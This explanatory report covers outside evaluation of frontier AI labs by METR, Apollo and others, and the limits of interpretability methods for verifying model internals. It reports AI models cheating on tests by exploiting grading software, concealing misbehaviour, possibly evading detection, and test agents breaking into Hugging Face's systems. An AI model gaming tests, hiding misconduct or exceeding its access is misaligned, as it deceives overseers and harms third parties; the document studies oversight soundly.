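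METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR treated cheating. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In some tasks, the model had exploited flaws in the test software to find the expected answers. Counting those attempts as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40), counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400). METR considers none of these figures robust. Whether the attempts count as failures or successes changes the estimate more than twentyfold, and a reader who hasn't seen them can't judge which were cheating.

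METR reports that it understood OpenAI's review to be a check for confidential material, and that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But this understanding was informal, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved or tried to conceal misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches such incidents would probably catch worse ones. If a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since training could have taught the model to avoid detection. No test like METR's could show whether such a model behaved better or was hiding its misbehaviour better. METR writes that evaluators need deep access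 to the developer's internal systems to tell the difference.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from another non-profit. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site and returned twice, for a total of six days.

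The three investigators had too much material to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described in their report as "significantly worse" than those of human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings often lacked key details or were wrong or overconfident. The investigators were inside the company but couldn't examine most of the evidence themselves. This was a practical limit, because more people and more weeks would have helped.

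### METR at Anthropic

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators a permanent place inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

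The last exclusion could matter for claims about internal states. An evaluator has to know what calculation each layer performs, which is part of the architecture, to compute activations independently. Without that information, she would probably have to use Anthropic's tools and trust their output.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute these publicly without revealing what they cover. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, again subject to redactions they can dispute. METR is in the third, which adds access similar to an employee's.

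#### The first results

Three publications by METR since then show that what evaluators are allowed to see can differ from what they are allowed to disclose. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read only the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

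METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, the project began before the new arrangement and is separate from it. METR had much better access than Jurkovic and colleagues. Over eleven weeks it saw data on training and computing power and the results of unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the rate as 1.3 to 3 times.

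Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR had to withhold more than Jurkovic and colleagues, who had seen little beyond a finished report, because its team had seen the kind of information that Anthropic most wants to keep from competitors.

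This may become the usual pattern, though two reviews are too few to be sure. An earlier exercise is evidence against it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

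The third publication, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), disagrees with Anthropic on one point. METR accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thinks they may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't examine the private data behind this view, so they have to take METR's word for it. But the disagreement is some evidence that METR says what it thinks.

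### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, they get access to model checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and they talk with staff, according to the announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each agreement covers a particular subject, and thezvi collects the details.

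| Assessor | Subject | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally |
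| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim is nearly about internal states. Goodfire examines internal states most directly, since its researchers study activations. The public may learn the least from this work, although Goodfire plans to publish what it learns as the work progresses.

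OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report that it declined.

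Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's records and, if it found one, report it without OpenAI's confirmation. If the engineer instead says that her team privately doubts the monitor, there may be no record to find. In that case, Apollo could publish only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

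Assessors also can't speak freely with every employee. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, argues that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An employee may know about a problem that evaluators wouldn't think to look for, and may hesitate to raise it if OpenAI must be told about the conversation first.

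Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Three former OpenAI safety researchers say the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They aren't neutral, since OpenAI had recently dismissed them and they are in a dispute with it, but they were closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face incident and have seen how the company deals with evaluators.

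OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Transluce and OpenAI plan to run a second, broader assessment lasting about eight weeks in early 2027.

### The case for keeping evidence private

Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. McCandlish defended the November redactions on both grounds in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work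 harder for others to check.

This is a reasonable argument, but an outsider can't tell how much of the redacted material it covers. The information most useful to a competitor may also be the most relevant to the risk, and the company judges both. METR has tried a partial remedy. Before publishing its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions against four criteria. This gives readers a second opinion on whether the company cut too much, but they still have to trust the reviewer.

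Funding raises a similar problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it but says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake has a reason to stay on good terms with its client, even if its fees don't depend on what it finds.

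### Taking an evaluator's word

Readers of METR's reports have to rely on its account of the evidence. The philosopher John Hardwig discussed this kind of dependence in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985). One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have done the whole experiment, so even its authors accepted much of the paper on the word of others. Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think someone else has it, and that trusting an expert can then be more rational than working things out alone.

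A reader's trust in a favourable report should depend partly on whether an unfavourable one would have been published. Suppose an evaluator has an 80% chance of finding a serious flaw if a model has one, and never reports a flaw that isn't there. If she can publish freely, a sound model always gets a favourable report and a flawed model gets one 20% of the time. A favourable report therefore multiplies the odds that the model is sound by $1/0.2 = 5$.

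Suppose the developer can edit the evaluator's conclusions and turns half of the unfavourable reports into clean ones. A flawed model then gets a clean report $20\% + 40\% = 60\%$ of the time, and the report multiplies the odds by only about 1.7. Choosing which report to publish can have a similar effect. If a developer privately commissioned five such evaluators, and their chances of missing the flaw were independent, at least one would miss it with probability $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$. The developer could then publish that report without disclosing the others.

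If a developer can block whole reports but uses only one evaluator, a clean report still multiplies the odds by five, because blocking unfavourable reports doesn't create clean ones. But readers lose the warning that an unfavourable report would have given them, and if they don't know that an evaluation took place, they can't conclude anything from the absence of a report.

The terms of October and November mostly protect against altered conclusions, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI may remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. They do less to help readers judge whether the evaluator really would catch a flaw 80% of the time. Someone else has to see her methods and evidence to check that. Physicists who doubt a result can sometimes repeat the experiment with their own equipment, but nobody can repeat METR's assessment of Anthropic's unreleased models without Anthropic's permission.

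Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. She thinks the science of how people might lose control of AI is too immature for much talk of auditing. Companies rarely make structured claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control.

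Her point limits how far Hardwig's argument applies. A patient who trusts a radiologist also relies on training and methods that many other people have tested. Researchers who read evidence about AI risk have much less training and fewer methods of this kind to rely on. METR says that both its own staff and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Outsiders with different assumptions might interpret it differently if they could see it.

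Suppose METR's team examined the deployed model's activations and reported that the model had represented a particular user's conversation as a test. The user would no longer have to rely on Anthropic's word alone, but she would still have to trust that METR had read the activations correctly and that Anthropic had given it the right records. Cryptographic attestation could provide some assurance about the records. To check the reading, other researchers would need enough detail about METR's instrument to test it, and Anthropic might regard that detail as confidential.

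### Licensing a use without looking inside

*The Open Box Fallacy*, a paper from May 2026, argues that decisions to deploy AI should rest on calibrated checks of specific uses. A check is calibrated if its results match what later happens. For example, if 1% of a medical transcription tool's transcripts contain errors in testing, about 1% should contain errors in hospitals. A regulator could license the tool for transcription alone, keep checking samples against recordings and withdraw the licence if the error rate rose. If the paper is right, a regulator may not need internal evidence, and much of the negotiation over access would matter less.

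This approach has much in its favour. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without an agreed explanation of how they work, because they could observe the effects and the complications. The evidence is also easier to share, because a hospital can check transcripts against recordings itself, without needing the weights or having to trust an embedded evaluator. Internal evidence is not automatically better. A probe as unreliable as the one Heidari and colleagues built would be a poor basis for refusing a licence to a tool that makes few mistakes.

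The approach is weaker when failures are rare or hard to recognise. Ten thousand clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which might be tolerable for spelling mistakes in transcripts but not for an agent that controls a power station. If a model behaves differently under test, the results won't be a reliable guide to its behaviour in real use, and the regulator may discover this only after a failure. She can compare transcripts with recordings, but may have nothing to compare with the work of an agent that writes security software and occasionally leaves a subtle hole in it.

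Licences for specific uses also don't cover tasks that no regulator listed, and a general-purpose agent can take on such tasks. Some of the risk also arises before a product reaches customers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so a licence to deploy the finished product would have come too late to prevent this.

The case for licensing without internal evidence is therefore strong for narrow tools whose mistakes people can see and correct. For agents with broad powers, a regulator would also want to know whether good behaviour reflects the model's goals or only how it acts when someone may be checking. Checks on particular uses can't settle that question, which METR also raised about future models that show fewer signs of misbehaviour.

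## Full access: when several explanations fit the same network

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator the weights, the code and every activation for any input she chooses. She can stop the model halfway through a calculation, change a number and let it continue. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare an evaluator with this access to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will.

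A researcher with full access to a network still has to work out which procedure its numbers carry out, and two researchers with the same access can disagree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) mentions two teams that studied how a model solves one algorithmic task. Each team published an explanation that appeared valid, but the two mechanisms are inconsistent.

### Probes, circuits, dictionaries and swaps

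Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover a network's procedure from its internals. Their tools include probes like the one Heidari and colleagues built. If a probe can separate sentences with singular subjects from sentences with plural ones, the activations contain information about grammatical number, but the network may not use it.

A circuit is a part of the network that does some job by itself. To find one, a researcher deletes neurons and connections and checks whether the remainder gives the same answers. If twelve neurons out of a thousand are enough to choose correctly between "is" and "are", those twelve and their connections form a circuit for that choice.

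A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, is a direction in activation space. The activations for the word "Seine" might be 3 times one feature plus 2 times another, with thousands of others at zero. People or language models then look at the texts that activate each feature and label it, perhaps as "rivers" or "Paris".

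Causal abstraction starts with a guess at the algorithm and tests whether the network's insides behave like it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of a tiny network with four inputs. The guess is that it checks whether the first two inputs match, checks whether the last two match, and then reports whether the two results agree. Two of its neurons compute

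$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

If the first two inputs match, both neurons are zero. Otherwise one of them is positive. So $h_1 = h_2$ should mean "the first pair matches". To test this, a researcher runs the network on (1, 1, 0, 0), where both pairs match and the answer is yes. She then runs it on (1, 0, 0, 0), copies $h_1$ and $h_2$ from this run into the first one, and lets the first run finish. According to the algorithm, the answer should change to no, because the first pair now counts as different. The network's answer does change to no. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree.

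Trained networks rarely have such tidy neurons, because they tend to spread each piece of information over many neurons. Researchers therefore first apply an alignment map, which re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, and make the swaps in those coordinates. The simplest maps only rotate the coordinates. The results depend heavily on how flexible a map the researcher allows.

### 45,543 readings of one small network

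Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's standard tests pick out a single explanation. They used networks small enough to let them check candidates exhaustively, and trained them on simple logical tasks. One was XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, including

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
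- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The formulas always give the same answer, but their intermediate values differ.

| A, B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intermediate values of "(A or B) and not (A and B)" don't show which input was 1. The other formula's intermediate values do, but they don't distinguish two zeros from two ones. Neither pair of values determines the other, so the formulas describe different procedures rather than one procedure in two notations.

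The researchers' XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried every circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. For example, a neuron whose activation is A + B takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. It is an "or" gate with a cut-off between 0 and 1, and an "and" gate with a cut-off between 1 and 2. Later neurons rule out some of these readings, but an average of 535.8 per circuit remained, or 45,543 in all. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where either one fitted. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

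Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but this effect levelled off after four gates.

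Spare capacity probably explains much of this. A layer with enough neurons can keep all four inputs distinct. It then contains enough information to recover the intermediate values of both formulas, so a researcher who looks for either set will find it. A network can also contain two circuits that each perform the whole computation. In that case both circuit claims are true, and the only mistake would be to say that either circuit is unique.

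Méloux and colleagues caution that toy networks differ drastically from large language models, so the problem may not carry over. But they think anyone who believes it disappears at scale should have to show why. They couldn't list all the circuits in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain even one, the whole network has at least 3,209.

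Evidence from somewhat larger models is mixed. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines six language models with GPT-2's design on a task where the model must name the person who receives something. The researchers looked for the smallest set of attention heads (components that move information between words) that carries the answer. In each of the five models that differed only in their random starting weights, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was enough. GPT-2 itself needed three heads. So the search sometimes has a unique answer if the researcher uses coarser parts and asks for the smallest set. But that answer depends on the threshold for success, and some of the five models needed three heads when swaps had to work more than 95% of the time.

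### Any algorithm in any network

The alignments that Méloux and colleagues counted were at least limited by the networks' few neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be as complicated as the researcher likes. They prove that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

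- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, for the algorithm's steps to fit.

Roughly, the theorem holds because an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. The activations still identify the input, so the map can have a separate entry for each pair of runs the researcher might mix. Because every output is reachable, each entry can hold activations that produce the output the algorithm requires, with almost no contribution from the network.

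The experiments suggest that such maps can be found in practice. The researchers used Pythia, a family of open language models, and the same kind of task as He and colleagues. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should name Juana. Untrained models with random weights can't do this. But with a flexible map, their interchange accuracy was near-perfect at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These networks don't meet the theorem's condition that the network solves the task, so the map itself must have learned to do it.

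The maps' accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in their training data. In the matching-pairs task, an algorithm that copies the first input also stayed near 50% accuracy with every type of map, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that anyone can learn it from examples.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

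Philosophers made a similar argument decades earlier. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, the kind of machine that Moore studied. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B for seven steps. A rock changes slightly from moment to moment, so over the same period it passes through seven physical states, $s_1$ to $s_7$. We can define A as "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and B as "$s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton does. John Searle argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the molecules in his wall could be said to run the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in their movements matches the program's structure. He concluded that computation is something an observer reads into an object, not a physical fact about it.

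David Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. To implement a program, a system must also be disposed to make the right transitions in cases that didn't arise. If a different input would have moved the automaton to state C, it would also have had to move the rock to the matching state. Chalmers found that a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet even this condition for simple automata. He therefore also required the program's states to have parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the system.

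Causal abstraction meets most of Chalmers's demands, because it tests what would happen if a particular part had a different value. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. The theorem doesn't apply to rocks, since a rock doesn't solve the task, but it suggests that causal structure can't identify a network's algorithm unless something else restricts the mapping.

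Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm that aligns with it, even if the map between them is contorted, because the map would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. They think most of these algorithms don't explain much. They also say that Sutter and colleagues found the maps very hard to learn, but this is true only for the copying algorithm.

### Features that change with the random seed

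Sparse autoencoders can also give different explanations of the same network, even though they don't need a guess at the algorithm. If an autoencoder's features are really the ones the model uses, a second training run should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features.

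Researchers usually compare two runs by pairing up their features and counting a pair as a match if the cosine of the angle between them is above 0.7, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) explains. Matching features can therefore be up to about 45 degrees apart. This standard is stricter than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

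Small dictionaries are much more consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a 15-feature autoencoder five times, and an average of 93.3% of the features matched between runs.

Joshi and colleagues explain why low reconstruction error can't settle which features are right. If $r$ turns activations $x$ into features and $q$ turns them back, then for any reversible way $m$ of mixing the features,

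$$q\big(r(x)\big) = (q \circ m)\big((m^{-1} \circ r)(x)\big).$$

The mixed features reconstruct the activations exactly as well as the originals. Training the autoencoder to use few features at a time rules out many of these mixtures, but several different dictionaries can still score about equally.

Some of the disagreement between runs may be harmless. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. Even these tend to cover the same region of activation space from one run to the next, much as two surveyors could describe the same field using different axes, one north and east, the other northeast and northwest.

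An evaluator who finds a feature labelled "this is a test" should train several autoencoders and check whether the feature reappears. Finding it again rules out an accident of one run, but the label could still be wrong in every run. If the feature doesn't reappear, she may still be able to make a claim about the region it belongs to.

### Rival theories in physics

Scientists have long faced rival theories that fit the same evidence. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on other theories and on assumptions about the instruments. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. An interpretability researcher has the same problem when a swap doesn't have the predicted effect. Her algorithm or her alignment map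 may be wrong, or another part of the network may have compensated.

W. V. Quine extended the point to all knowledge in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He argued that people can hold on to any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Similarly, a researcher with an unrestricted alignment map can keep her favourite algorithm and adjust the map until the algorithm fits the network.

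Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin answered this kind of argument in "Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination" (1991). They pointed out that what scientists can observe changes over time, so later evidence may favor one of two theories that both fit all of today's evidence. They also argued that theories with the same observable consequences needn't be equally well supported, since evidence can support a theory indirectly. For example, continental drift implies that climates have changed and that rocks should show traces of old magnetic alignments. The magnetic evidence supports continental drift, and through it the claim about climates, even though that claim doesn't involve magnetism.

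The first part of their reply is weaker for neural networks, because an observer with full access already has all the numbers, and a better instrument would not give her more. But she can still try new inputs and new kinds of intervention, and study how the network changed during training. Méloux and colleagues had full access and checked thousands of candidates by brute force, so more computing power would not have decided between the explanations that fit equally well. The obstacle therefore looks like a limit in principle, but only relative to the tests they used. A stricter test might rule out many of the rival explanations.

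Similar networks also seem to offer indirect support for an explanation. If most networks of a certain design learned to add by carrying digits, that would be a reason to think the next one does too, even if another algorithm fitted it equally well. He and colleagues' results suggest some caution. They trained 30 small networks that all reached 100% accuracy on the same task, but the smallest sufficient set varied in size, with two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

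#### When two explanations are really one

Some rivals may not be rivals at all. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which they describe as positing different entities while making identical predictions. For a weight of mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, at position $x$ with velocity $v$, the Lagrangian form starts from

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2,$$

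and the Hamiltonian form uses momentum $p$ instead of velocity:

$$H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2.$$

Both forms lead to the same law of motion: mass times acceleration equals $-kx$. Since $p = mv$, anyone can translate a statement from one form into the other. Philosophers still debate whether the two describe the same world, but an engineer loses nothing by treating them as one theory.

The same test is useful for networks. The networks $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(6x)$ do the same calculation and differ only in the units of the neuron's activation. The two XOR formulas are different because no translation connects their intermediate values. Memorising sums and carrying digits are also conflicting explanations, and in this case an experiment could show the difference. If someone suppresses the carry while a digit-carrying network adds 27 and 35, the network should produce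 52 instead of 62. A network that had memorised the sums would have no carry to suppress.

Translation can also make different procedures look alike. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that compares the first two inputs and works out the final answer directly from all four. It never compares the last two separately, but the result of that comparison can be recovered, because the last two inputs match exactly when the first comparison and the final answer agree. So a translation exists between this circuit and the one that compares both pairs, though changing one of the translated values can require rewiring the circuit. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement between an algorithm and a network under corresponding interventions doesn't establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is.

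Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Mathematical Philosophy* defends the view that a network has one ideal explanation, which consists of its internal computations. Other explanations are faithful to the extent that their intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. This standard excludes an algorithm that only reproduces the network's outputs. But a researcher still needs a rule for matching a step such as "carry the one" to several thousand activation values, and much of the disagreement is about which rules are acceptable.

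### Ways to narrow the field

#### Simple maps

One option is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues' results give some support for this. The largest Pythia model they used began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout, even before training. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's own ability, as a good measure's should, although it was sometimes higher. The researchers lean towards linear maps but say they can't formally justify this preference. Linear maps may also miss some information, since some small networks store it nonlinearly.

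They can also find things that aren't there, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows. In the paper's thought experiment, a language model has a direction that determines whether it writes "is" or "are". An added neuron records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. Suppose the neuron reads −2 for a man and +2 for a woman, and the number direction reads −1 for singular and +1 for plural, so "the man" is at (−2, −1) and "the woman" is at (2, −1).

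Suppose the alignment map picks out the diagonal between the two directions. Copying the woman's value on the diagonal into the man's sentence moves that sentence's activations by 2 along both axes, to (0, 1). The number direction now indicates plural, and the model writes "are". The experiment appears to show that the model uses gender to choose the verb, although the gender neuron does nothing. The researchers call this a parasite feature and found such features in trained models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. In the thought experiment, a researcher could expose the illusion by changing the gender neuron alone and seeing no effect.

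#### Simple explanations

Researchers could also prefer the simplest explanation that passes. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. *Evaluating Explanations* adds that simplicity could mean positing few entities, having a short description or being computable by a short program, and these measures may rank explanations differently.

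The paper also recommends explanations that are hard to vary, a term from the physicist David Deutsch. It scores an explanation $E$ by

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity, and calls $E$ hard to vary if no small change to it improves the score. This is a sensible guard against adding exceptions to save a bad theory. But two quite different explanations can both pass, just as a mountain range can have more than one peak.

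#### New predictions

Predicting new cases is a more demanding test. The flexible maps that worked on random networks failed on unfamiliar names, so a researcher who tried new names would have seen the problem. Geiger and colleagues think good explanations should generalise in this way. For example, a child who really compares pairs of shapes and then compares the results should also succeed with arrows. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would do on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

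Testing on new cases seems the best of the remedies, because it penalises maps that only memorise. It cannot show that an explanation is unique, since two explanations may make the same predictions for all the new cases. A regulator may also care most about situations unlike any the researcher tried.

#### Useful instruments

A researcher might also stop asking which explanation is true. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of the features the model uses. A hospital that wants to catch bad transcripts could use a feature that predicts errors without needing to know whether the model uses it.

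Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and then fail in use. They point to probes that stopped working when the kind of text changed. Usefulness is enough for a tool that someone can keep checking against results, but it is less reassuring for an alarm that has to work the first time, in a situation nobody has seen.

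#### Weaker claims

Sometimes a researcher can avoid the problem by claiming less. He and colleagues study claims such as "some set of at most two heads carries the answer", which can be true even if several sets do. They show how many experiments such a claim needs. Let $D$ be the average information that one experiment gives about whether the truth is the actual mechanism or the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. To keep the chance of a false claim below $\alpha$, a researcher needs on average at least

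$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

experiments. If $D = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is about 300. If $D = 0$, no number of experiments is enough, because some mechanism that falsifies the claim gives the same results or comes arbitrarily close to doing so. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the researchers confirmed 220 of the 223 claims about circuits that they tested.

So an outsider with full access can verify some modest claims about mechanisms. A good candidate is the claim that two particular attention heads are sufficient for a behavior on a given set of prompts. An outsider usually can't verify the broader claim that those heads are how the model produces the behavior.

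### Whose mistake is it?

The claim that a model represented a conversation as a test is harder to weaken in this way, because it is about what a pattern of activations stands for. Geiger and colleagues count a pattern as representing something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the thing.

Heidari and colleagues' probe direction does fairly well on the first two. It carried some information about whether a prompt came from a test, and pushing activations along it changed what three of the six models wrote. But *Parasite Features* shows why changing a model's output this way is weaker evidence than it seems. A direction could track tests and also affect what a model writes about tests, even if the model never uses the direction's information about tests when it writes about them.

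The third condition raises a different problem. Suppose the probe gives a real user's conversation a score typical of tests. The model may have mistaken the user for an evaluator, as the probe indicates, or it may have represented the user correctly and the probe was wrong. An observer with access to every weight and activation can recompute the score, but it will be the same under both explanations. To choose between them, she would need to know what the model does elsewhere when it makes this mistake, or have tested the probe on models whose representations she already knew.

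## How much computation a check requires

Some claims about a model cover every input it could receive, or every set of neurons inside it. One example is the claim that no 100-token prompt will reveal a model's password. Nobody can run all $10^{500}$ such prompts to check this, but the weights might offer a shortcut. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives some idea of when to expect one.

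### Rice's theorem and its scope

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of what programs compute, such as never printing a certain password. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether that program has it. Some writers take the theorem to show that nobody can verify an advanced AI system.

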